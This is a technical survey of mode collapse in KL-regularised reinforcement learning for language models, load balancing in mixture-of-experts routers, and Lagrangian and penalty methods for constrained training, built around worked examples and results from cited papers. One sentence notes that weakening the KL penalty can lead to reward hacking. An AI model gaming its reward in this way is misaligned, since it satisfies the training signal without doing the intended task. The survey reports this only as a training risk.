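A KL penalty towards the original model avoids rewarding nonsense, because the original model rarely produces it. But the penalty also preserves the original model's preferences among good answers. The KL-regularised optimum gives any two answers the ratio

π(a₁)/π(a₂) = (ρ(a₁)/ρ(a₂)) · e^((r(a₁) − r(a₂))/b)

where ρ is the reference policy, r is the reward and b is the KL coefficient. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to ask whether the optimum is diverse. Suppose there are two acceptable answers, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the rarer one.

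| Coefficient b | Equal rewards | Rarer answer scores 0.1 more | Rarer answer scores 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 94% | 0.07% |
| 0.001 | 10% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

When the rewards are equal, the answers keep their 9:1 ratio at any coefficient. When the rarer answer scores 0.1 more, a coefficient of 0.02 multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. A coefficient of 0.001 multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so a tiny difference in reward can remove one answer almost completely. If the difference is only an error in a reward model, the loss of diversity brings no benefit.

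An entropy bonus is as sensitive to unequal rewards as a KL penalty. But when the rewards are equal, its optimal policy gives each of the two answers half the time, because its reference distribution is uniform.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal policy is often not diverse. They count a policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. The optimum fails that standard when the KL coefficient b is small and rewards differ, or when rewards are equal but the reference policy strongly prefers one answer. In the second case, though, the KL term only preserves the reference policy's imbalance among correct answers, rather than reducing their diversity.

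In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B received a reward of 1 for outputting either 1 or 2 in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty explains why 1 stayed more common, but not why 2 disappeared. Unless the original model almost never output 2, something in training must have increased the imbalance.

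*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes one way this can happen. It analyses gradient ascent on expected reward for a policy with a separate logit for each outcome. The logit of outcome i rises at the rate p_i·A_i, where p_i is its probability and A_i is its reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same A, but the logit of the more common one rises faster because its p is larger.

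For example, suppose a policy starts with 45% on one correct answer, 5% on another and 50% on a wrong answer. Solving these equations with no KL or entropy term gives the following results:

| Accuracy reached | Ratio of common to rare correct answer | Rare answer's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 9 | 10% |
| 90% | 25 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 80 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 250 | 0.4% |

The rare answer loses most of its share even though it earns the same reward. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable and that KL and entropy terms can only soften it. But their theorem covers only expected reward. Adding a KL term changes the objective, and the optimum in this example would then have a 9:1 ratio. The theorem explains collapse when there is no penalty, or when the penalty is too weak to matter during the run, but it doesn't show that every penalty must fail.

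Sampling noise can also reduce diversity. Huang, Yan and colleagues show that an ideal update with pass/fail rewards multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Real updates use a few samples, so the proportions drift. Suppose two correct answers start at 50% each, and noise moves them to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. They prove that such noise lowers expected entropy under a condition on how entropy curves along each update.

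A network's limited flexibility may also contribute to collapse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame reverse KL for concentrating a model on a few regions of its target. According to the earlier paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, minimising reverse KL needn't do this if the model is flexible enough to match the whole target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that aren't flexible enough. Suppose a network can learn either a narrow policy that is right 99.9% of the time with a KL divergence of 5, or a varied one that is right 95% of the time with a KL divergence of 1. The narrow policy has the higher total when the KL coefficient b is below about 0.012. A small coefficient can therefore favour collapse even if an ideal network could be both accurate and varied.

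Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study the loss of whole reasoning strategies. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two related algorithms, and two versions of GRPO that added either a KL penalty or a penalty based on the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. Accuracy rose at first and later dropped abruptly with all five methods. They argue that training concentrates on one strategy, while solving varied problems requires several.

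They also prove that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty prevents this concentration if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough compared with b. The bottom row of the two-answer table shows the same effect. The theorem doesn't apply when the best strategies earn equal rewards. The runs are more worrying for developers than the theorem because accuracy collapsed even with a penalty in place.

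### Evidence that KL terms help

The guarantee in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that every output keeps some probability is too weak to ensure useful diversity, because a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies it. Experiments give better evidence that a KL penalty helps. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained a policy to choose among 100 actions, where two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both groups at every positive coefficient they tried. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. With GRPO and a KL penalty, the model kept solving new problems as they drew more samples. It still used relatively few kinds of route, and adding a reward for variety increased the number considerably.

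Huang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems for 20 epochs. Without a KL penalty, the model did better on problems similar to its training data, but its performance collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 set. They also found that a strong KL penalty severely limited the reward, so the coefficient that best preserves diversity may not give the best accuracy on familiar problems.

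*SAGE* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that weakening the KL penalty can raise pass@k but often destabilises training, leading to reward hacking or lower pass@1. Changing the divergence may work better. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) used samples from the initial policy to keep the trained model's coverage broad, and improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database-query tasks. Their penalty is an f-divergence, as are both directions of KL. With any f-divergence, the optimum scales the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so it doesn't raise the relative share of rarer ones. Any benefit among such answers must therefore come from preventing losses during training.

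### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of rare good answers just enough to cancel the reference's preference. It picks a common answer z above a quality threshold as an anchor, and gives every other answer a above the threshold the reward

r(z) + b(log ρ(z) − log ρ(a))

In the two-answer example with b = 0.02, this adds 0.044 to the rarer answer's reward and makes an even split optimal. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs came close to that split while still learning the correct format. On open-ended chat prompts, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MARA and reverse KL scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for a similar method without MARA. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, but a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly, from 0.192 to 0.186.

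MARA makes accurate rewards more important. If a misleading answer passes the threshold, its target probability rises to match that of the good answers, however rare it was under the reference policy.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, a method they call inverse probability scaling. Their version of GRPO estimates this frequency from the sampled group of answers and sets a lower limit on it to prevent extreme rewards. If a group of 16 contains 12 copies of one correct answer and 4 of another, each copy of the rarer answer gets three times the reward. Without other terms in the objective, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

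They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of tasks where several answers fit the evidence and all the valid ones are known. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that the trained models found, averaged over five seeds. All three methods included a KL penalty. FlowRL is an earlier method that also tries to match probabilities to rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
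|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method depends on recognising when two answers represent the same outcome. If all 16 texts in a group count as different, each has a frequency of 1/16, so they are all scaled by the same amount. Results on causal graphs also ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and the lower limit.

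Inverse probability scaling also replaces the target objective. If one outcome earns a reward of 1 and 100 others earn 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. This may be right for generating many candidate molecules, but not for a system that has to give one good answer.

Both MARA and inverse probability scaling found more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an existing drug-design method. On a task called ALL-AMIDE with a reward threshold of 0.8, Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 molecules for inverse probability scaling and 1 for REINVENT. GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,635 for MARA and 5,433 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold. The large difference between the two REINVENT counts suggests that the settings differed, so the sizes of the two gains aren't comparable.

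In Mesh Learning, Huang, Xu and Li give the model prompts that suggest different strategies during training and add a term that stops any one strategy from improving much faster than the rest. They report gains over strong baselines of up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models.

### Changing the penalty

Huang, Yan and colleagues keep the reward but use a conditional KL term, which compares the trained policy π with the reference policy ρ only among correct answers. For each correct answer in a group, the code computes log(π/ρ), subtracts the average over the correct answers, and penalises the deviation. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer, there is no penalty.

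With pass/fail rewards, conditional KL doesn't penalise gains in accuracy if the network can represent the solution. A policy can move from 30% to 100% accuracy with zero conditional KL if it keeps the original proportions among correct answers, whereas the ordinary reverse KL would be 1.2. In practice, a network's answers share parameters, and conditional KL still hurt performance somewhat in experiments. At coefficients that preserved variety among correct answers about equally well, 1 for conditional KL and 0.3 for ordinary KL, training with conditional KL gave consistently higher accuracy. Neither term makes rare correct answers more common relative to other correct answers.

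### Reward budgeting

Jia and colleagues' method, reward budgeting, aims to prevent an early plateau rather than to preserve diversity. It gives each question a total reward of 1, shared equally among its correct answers. If only one of eight answers is correct, that answer receives 1. If seven are correct, each receives 1/7, so questions the model already answers well have less influence on training. Higher accuracy on any single question is still always better, but when the model can't solve every question, the method puts more weight on the harder ones.

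They tested it on five benchmarks with six training methods, including two designed to control entropy. Average scores rose by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some gains on individual benchmarks involve few questions. For example, a 10-point rise on the 2024 AIME competition is three of its 30 problems.

Removing the KL penalty from Qwen3-8B's GRPO runs made little difference to the average score, which rose from 59.9% to 60.3% without reward budgeting and fell from 66.5% to 65.7% with it. Reward budgeting generally lowered entropy while improving accuracy, so higher entropy wasn't necessary to get past the plateau in these runs.

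## What happens when a load-balancing loss competes with the task?

A similar collapse can occur among the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model. Many layers of such a model contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion per token.

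Without a load-balancing loss, the router sends most of the tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training learns more, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. The other experts learn little, so their parameters are wasted. Imbalance also slows the hardware, because large models spread their experts over many processors and each layer has to wait for the busiest one. Balance is therefore partly an aid to learning next-token prediction and partly a separate goal, hardware efficiency.

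### The standard balancing loss

For each token, the router gives every expert a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and picks the K experts with the highest ones. The usual balancing loss is

α · E · Σ f_i P_i

Here E is the number of experts, f_i is the share of token assignments going to expert i, P_i is the router's average probability for that expert, and α is the coefficient. The table gives the loss before multiplying by α, for four experts and one expert per token.

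| Router | Token shares | Average probabilities | E · Σ f_i P_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1 |
| Unbalanced | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Collapsed, strong preference | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.88 |
| Collapsed, slight preference | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.12 |

In the last row, the router gives the first expert a slightly higher probability than the others for every token. That expert therefore receives every token, yet the load-balancing loss is close to its value for a balanced router.

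A tiny change in the logits usually leaves the token counts unchanged, so f_i contributes no gradient and the loss acts only through P_i. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, derive the gradient for one token's logit for expert k:

(α/T) · s_k · (E f_k − Σ s_i E f_i)

T is the number of tokens in the batch, s_i is the router's probability for expert i on this token, and E f_k is expert k's load relative to its fair share. In the unbalanced example, the relative load is 2.8 for the first expert and 0.4 for each of the others. For a token with the average probabilities, the gradient is 0.59α/T for the first logit and −0.20α/T for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first logit and raises the others, regardless of which expert would process the token best.

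The language-modelling loss also has a gradient on the same logits. If the first expert predicts this token better, that gradient raises the first logit. Each update adds the two gradients, and training settles where they cancel.

Suppose there are two experts, and the first has probability p and receives the same share of the tokens. The language-modelling gradient always pushes the first logit up and the second down with a force of 0.001 per token. The balancing loss pushes back with a force of 2αp(1 − p)(2p − 1). The forces cancel when the first expert has 51% of the tokens at α = 0.1, and 60% at α = 0.01. At α = 0.005 the balancing force is too weak at every split, so the first expert ends up with nearly all the tokens.

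The balancing loss biases training because its gradient vanishes at an even split of tokens across experts rather than at the target solution. Tokens are drawn to popular experts partly because of early luck and partly because of real differences in how well the experts handle a token. Counteracting the effect of luck helps the target objective, but the loss counteracts both effects equally.

### Replacing the loss with a bias

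Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* by training models with the load-balancing coefficient α set to 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Small coefficients gave poor balance, while large ones noticeably raised perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

The researchers, most of them at DeepSeek, then proposed a method that balances the experts without adding anything to the loss. Each expert has a bias, which starts at zero, and every training step works as follows:

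1. For each token, choose the K experts with the highest score plus bias.
2. Combine the outputs of the chosen experts, weighting them by their original scores without the biases.
3. Update the network using the language-modelling loss alone, treating the biases as constants.
4. Count the tokens each expert received. Lower the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount u, and raise the bias of every underloaded one by u.

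For example, suppose every batch contains the same four tokens, the scores don't change, and each token goes to one of two experts:

| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At first, all four tokens go to expert 1. With u = 0.001, each batch moves the two biases 0.002 further apart. Token C switches to expert 2 after about 50 batches and token D after about 100. The loads are then equal, so the biases stop changing.

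The update uses counts from earlier batches because using the current text's counts would let later tokens influence how the model processes earlier ones. The older Expert Choice method, in which each expert picks its own tokens, has this flaw. It balances the load perfectly, but Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model the assignments could leak more than 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token, which the model can't see when it generates text.

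One experiment compared the bias method with a balancing loss at α = 0.001. MaxVio is the busiest expert's excess load as a fraction of its fair share, so a MaxVio of 0.72 means that expert received 72% more tokens than its fair share.

| Model size | Training tokens | Method | Perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | Balancing loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
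| 3 billion | 200 billion | Balancing loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | 200 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

Balance improved greatly, but perplexity fell by only about 0.6%. The balancing loss's coefficient, α = 0.001, had been chosen as a compromise between balance and perplexity. A further test used a different scoring function and the coefficient that gave the lowest perplexity, and the perplexity gap almost disappeared (9.604 against 9.599).

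Hou and Yurtsever explain why the bias balances load better than the balancing loss. While an expert stays overloaded, its bias keeps falling, so the correction grows until the imbalance is gone. The loss responds only to the current imbalance, so some imbalance has to remain to offset the language-modelling gradient. They also tested a bias that moves in proportion to the load error instead of by a fixed amount. After a sudden change in the training data, it brought the load closer to balance than the original bias method or the balancing loss did, at similar perplexity.

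### The bias as a primal-dual algorithm

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) shows that the method approximately solves an assignment problem. The goal is to maximise the total score while giving each token K experts and each expert an equal load. In the four-token example, sending all four tokens to expert 1 gives a total of 3.0. The best balanced assignment gives 2.7 and moves C and D because they lose the least by switching.

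In this problem, the assignments are the primal variables and the biases are the dual variables, or Lagrange multipliers. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between finding the best assignment under the current biases and adjusting the biases of experts with too many or too few tokens. Solving the problem exactly for every layer and batch would take too long, so the bias method makes only one adjustment per batch.

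Han and Zhong's first guarantee assumes that the scores stay the same from batch to batch and contain no ties. Under these assumptions, if u is small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of its fair share and stays there. Their experiments used 64 experts, six per token, and about 262,000 tokens per batch, so the fair share was 24,576 tokens and the margin was 63.

However, this guarantee holds only if u is less than half the smallest gap between any two tokens' score differences (the last column of the example). With 262,000 tokens and differences between −1 and 1, two of the differences must lie within 0.000008 of each other, so u must be below 0.000004. The usual value of 0.001 is more than 250 times too large, so the guarantee doesn't cover the method as developers use it.

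The second guarantee allows random scores if each expert's scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also uses a different update, which is proportional to the load error and shrinks as 1/n after n batches. The regret, the accumulated gap in the dual objective between the biases used and the best fixed biases, then grows only logarithmically with the number of batches.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) points out that neither analysis lets the scores respond to the biases. In real training, the router and the experts keep learning from the assignments that the biases produce. The guarantees therefore cover how well the method balances a given router, but don't establish that balancing leaves the language model's solution unchanged.

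Han and Zhong also trained 1-billion-parameter models on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using 216 runs to select the settings. The bias method had a lower validation loss than the balancing loss (3.654 against 3.690) but balanced the load slightly less evenly. Wang and colleagues got a different result for balance, perhaps because Han and Zhong's search selected α = 1 for the balancing loss, a thousand times the value Wang and colleagues used.

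### The effects that remain

Removing the balancing gradient still leaves some distortion. In the four-token example, C and D still go to expert 2, which has the lower score, so expert 2 learns from them instead of expert 1. The router's training also changes, because its gradient comes only through the weights of the chosen experts.

Hernanz measures how strongly the biases affect routing by their span, the difference between the largest and smallest bias in a layer. If the router already spreads tokens evenly, the span stays near zero. In small models with 55 million active parameters, switching from the AdamW optimiser to Muon, which many recent open models use, raised the average span in the first MoE layer from 0.084 to 0.194. Router scores in these models lie between 0 and 1, so biases that far apart can send a token to an expert with a clearly lower score.

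The biases also took hundreds of steps to cancel a preference that all tokens shared, while the busiest expert in the first MoE layer received on average four to seven times its fair share. A faster update halved the rise in the span and removed most of the overload after the learning rate's initial warm-up. But Wang and colleagues had found that too fast an update makes the biases fluctuate late in training.

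### Balancing over a larger batch

The choice between a loss and a bias may matter less than how much text the balance is measured over. Training software splits each batch into micro-batches for different processors and often computes the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. A micro-batch may contain only a few texts, sometimes all from one domain.

Suppose a router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4. If the batch is half code and half prose, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens. If the router is also confident in these choices, the loss over the whole batch is 1, the value for perfect balance. But if one micro-batch contains only code and another only prose, the loss on each is 2. The micro-batch loss therefore discourages specialisation even when the overall load is balanced.

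In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the difference by sharing token counts between processors. The table gives perplexity and, in brackets, the number of texts used to measure balance.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Method | Small scope | Large scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Balancing loss | 8.167 (4) | 8.038 (512) |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Bias | 8.521 (4) | 8.080 (512) |
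| 15 billion | 400 billion | Balancing loss | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | Balancing loss | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128) |

The larger scope helped both methods, and at 512 texts the loss did slightly better than the bias. Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues reported may therefore have come from the larger scope, because they defined their balancing loss over a single sequence, whereas the bias used counts from a whole batch. Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's developers also found that the bias and a batch-wide loss gave similar results.

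Two further tests support their explanation. First, they computed the loss on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, keeping the number of tokens the same as in a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch, so the benefit came from more varied text rather than more tokens. Second, they reduced the coefficient of the micro-batch loss. Cutting it from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it to 0.001 gave 8.159. A smaller coefficient therefore couldn't correct most of the distortion, which came from requiring balance within each micro-batch.

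### What recent models use

Most recent open models balance load with a bias, often with a small balancing loss as well. The table is based on Hernanz's survey of the models' reports and configurations.

| Model | Balancing method |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Bias and balancing loss |
| GLM-5.3 | Bias and balancing loss |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Bias and balancing loss |
| Kimi K3 | Bias calculated from the previous batch's scores |
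| MiMo-V2.6 | Bias |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Balancing loss |

Kimi K3's developers replaced the fixed step because it adapts slowly or oscillates. A drawback of their method is that the target for each bias changes with every batch, which *ID Balancing* (2026) suggests is partly why such biases drifted more late in training. The Qwen team kept the loss but widened its scope. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says the earlier Qwen3 computed it over the whole batch, which allows experts to specialise by domain.

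A small load-balancing loss remains useful because the load can be balanced over a whole batch but uneven within it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that a bias with a broad scope can miss overloaded experts in a single sequence or on a single group of processors. DeepSeek-V4 adds a slight loss on each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance within it.

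Qiu and colleagues measured how load balancing affects training speed and perplexity in a 43-billion-parameter model. Batch-wide balancing increased the time per step from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds, mainly because some processors had more work than others. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main coefficient cut the time to 1.59 seconds but slightly distorted the result, raising perplexity from 5.779 to 5.795.

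*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that DeepSeek found the bias alone insufficient and worse than a balancing loss. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, in which the bias alone had the lower perplexity at both model sizes.

Using both methods together doesn't guarantee balance. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned router in its first few layers with a fixed hash function that assigns experts by token ID, so an expert can't receive more tokens as it improves.

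## Do fixed weights or enforced constraints give the intended trade-off?

The expert biases in a mixture-of-experts model are Lagrange multipliers, which training adjusts until each expert gets its share of the tokens. For most other requirements, developers add a penalty to the loss with a fixed coefficient. For example, a developer whose model has to fit in a phone's memory penalises the model's size and finds out after training whether it fits.

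Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed coefficient is often the wrong default for a requirement that the model must meet. There may be no coefficient that gives the right solution, finding a usable one can take many training runs, and developers can relax the requirement without anyone noticing. They recommend enforcing the requirement as a constraint instead, by minimising a loss f(x) while keeping another quantity g(x) at or below a limit e. The intended solution is then the x with the lowest loss that meets the limit, and distortion is a result's distance from that x.

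### A solution that no coefficient can reach

In their example, the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below e. As x grows, cos(x) falls and sin(x) rises, so the solution is the largest allowed x, arcsin(e). For e = 0.5, this is 0.524.

With a fixed coefficient c, we minimise cos(x) + c·sin(x). The second derivative, −cos(x) − c·sin(x), is negative between x = 0 and x = π/2, so the function is concave and its minimum is always at an endpoint. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

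| Coefficient | Solution x | cos(x) | sin(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 (breaks any limit below 1) |
| Above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (far stricter than needed) |
| Constrained solution for e = 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.866 | 0.5 |

When c = 1, the sum has the same value at both ends. When c = 0.577, its slope is zero at x = 0.524, but that point is a maximum.

The same thing can happen when choosing between models. Suppose three models use 1, 2 and 3 gigabytes of memory and have error rates of 10%, 8% and 2%. With a limit of 2 gigabytes, the middle model is best. But no weighted sum of error and memory would select it, because the coefficient on memory would have to be below 2 for it to beat the small model and above 6 for it to beat the large one.

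If we plot error against memory, the middle model lies above the straight line between the other two. A weighted sum can select only points on the lower convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points. In the cosine example, the trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and only its two ends lie on the envelope. Ramirez and colleagues add that checking for such a bulge in advance would require solving the constrained problem.

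If the loss and the limited quantity are both convex, this objection largely disappears, because the constrained solution also minimises a weighted sum of the two with the right coefficient. The KL-penalised objective for language models meets this condition if the policy can represent any distribution, since average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and KL divergence is convex. A limit on the divergence therefore has a matching coefficient b, but the value of b depends on the question. If the reference policy is right 30% of the time, a KL limit of 0.45 gives the same optimum as b = 0.5, whereas if it is right 1% of the time, the same limit corresponds to b = 0.31.

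### Coefficients that adjust themselves

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiplier λ and trains on

L = f(x) + λ(g(x) − e)

The model's parameters x move to lower L, and λ moves to raise it. Each training step first updates the multiplier,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(x) − e))

and then takes a gradient step on f(x) + λg(x). Here η is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier usually starts at zero, rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is below it. Setting η to zero gives a fixed coefficient. Unlike a schedule set by hand, the multiplier responds to how far the model is from the limit.

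For example, if the loss is (x − 1)² and the limit is x ≤ 0.5, λ starts at zero and x moves towards 1. Once x passes 0.5, λ starts to rise and pushes x back. The two effects balance at x = 0.5, where the loss has a slope of −1 and λ has reached 1.

This is a min-max game, so it can oscillate. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that the multiplier accumulates past violations. After a long period above the limit, the multiplier is large, so it keeps pushing the constrained value down after the limit has been met. The multiplier then shrinks, the value exceeds the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

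The curvature of the loss determines whether these cycles die out. The loss (x − 1)² curves upwards, which damps them. In the cosine example the Lagrangian curves downwards, and with e = 0.5 and equal step sizes, the eigenvalues at the solution are about 0.58 ± 0.65i. Their real part is positive, so the parameters spiral outwards however small the steps are.

Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying over part of each earlier step, didn't solve the problem. Sohrabi and colleagues tested several ways of updating the multipliers on a classification task that required every training point to be on the correct side of a boundary by a set margin. They tuned each method separately, but only their own converged to the correct multipliers. All the methods classified the training data perfectly, so accuracy alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

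Their method is based on a proportional–integral (PI) controller, a standard device in engineering. In its simplest form it sets the multiplier to

λ = κ_i × (sum of past violations) + κ_p × (current violation)

with negative values raised to zero. The plain update has only the first part. The second part shrinks as soon as the violation does, so it acts as a brake before the model reaches the limit. In the cosine example, the spiral turns inwards once κ_p exceeds about 1.5 for e = 0.5, or 4.6 for e = 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues used κ_p = 12 and reached arcsin(e) for every limit they tested.

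Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, connect this controller to the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969. When the constraint is that g(x) must equal e, the augmented Lagrangian adds the term (c/2)(g(x) − e)² to L. They prove that the two methods then produce exactly the same sequence of parameters if c = κ_p and the starting values match. For upper limits, the sequences can differ, but both methods have the same stable solutions.

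The squared term has zero slope where g(x) = e, so adding it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem. It adds upward curvature, which damps the oscillation. The squared-gradient penalty for GANs could also make false solutions stable, but Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the augmented Lagrangian's stable points are all local solutions of the constrained problem. Raising c increases the damping and makes more of these solutions reachable, but if c is too large, some directions become much steeper than others and training slows down. The equivalence requires updating the multiplier after every gradient step. When there are several gradient steps between updates, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly.

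### Penalties that start at the limit

A fixed-coefficient penalty can also apply only to the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism because the formula still includes the limit. The two main forms are a quadratic penalty, (c/2)·max(0, g(x) − e)², and a hinge, c·max(0, g(x) − e). The table compares them with the weighted sum for the loss (x − 1)² and the limit x ≤ 0.5.

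| Coefficient c | Weighted sum | Quadratic penalty | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −49 | 0.510 | 0.5 |

The quadratic penalty always leaves a small violation, because its slope is zero at the limit and can't balance the slope of the loss there. In this example, the violation is 1/(2 + c), where c is the penalty coefficient. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that, for equality constraints, the penalised solutions approach the constrained one as the coefficient goes to infinity. But a large coefficient makes the function steep, so gradient descent needs smaller steps. At c = 100, the step size must be below about 0.02 where the limit is violated, compared with 1 for the loss alone.

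The augmented Lagrangian avoids such large coefficients. In its classic form, it minimises the function fully, adds c times the remaining violation to λ, and repeats. With c fixed at 10, the first four rounds give x = 0.583, 0.514, 0.502 and 0.5004. The coefficient must exceed some threshold, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* notes, but it doesn't need to grow without limit.

The hinge is an exact penalty, meaning that a finite coefficient gives the constrained solution. According to *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011), the coefficient must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is 1 here. The drawback is the kink at the limit, and *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) shows that an exact penalty of this kind usually can't be smooth at the solution. With c = 10, the slope jumps from −1 just below the limit to 9 just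 above it. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step from just above the limit moves x down by 0.9, so the step size has to shrink for training to settle.

If the problem isn't convex, setting the hinge weight c above the multiplier may not be enough. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) guarantees that the hinge gives the best constrained solution if L, with the multiplier at its optimal value, never falls below the constrained minimum. The cosine example doesn't meet this condition. At e = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.577, but the hinge has its lowest value at arcsin(e) only when c is above 1.73. Even then, a run that starts close to π/2 moves to π/2 and stays there.

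Developers have often preferred penalties because they expected multipliers to be unreliable. In *Constrained Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation*, Bateson, Dolz and colleagues (2021) trained networks to outline organs and spinal discs in medical scans and used known anatomy to limit the size of each region. They chose a quadratic penalty because they thought alternating updates to the network and the multipliers might take too much computation and become unstable. They acknowledged that the penalty doesn't guarantee the network meets the limits.

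### Two experiments

Ramirez and colleagues tested how much tuning a fixed coefficient needs. In their first experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its weights. They searched for a coefficient that would bring the share of active weights within one percentage point of the limit, halving the search range on a logarithmic scale after each run.

| Run | Coefficient | Active weights | Training accuracy |
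|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
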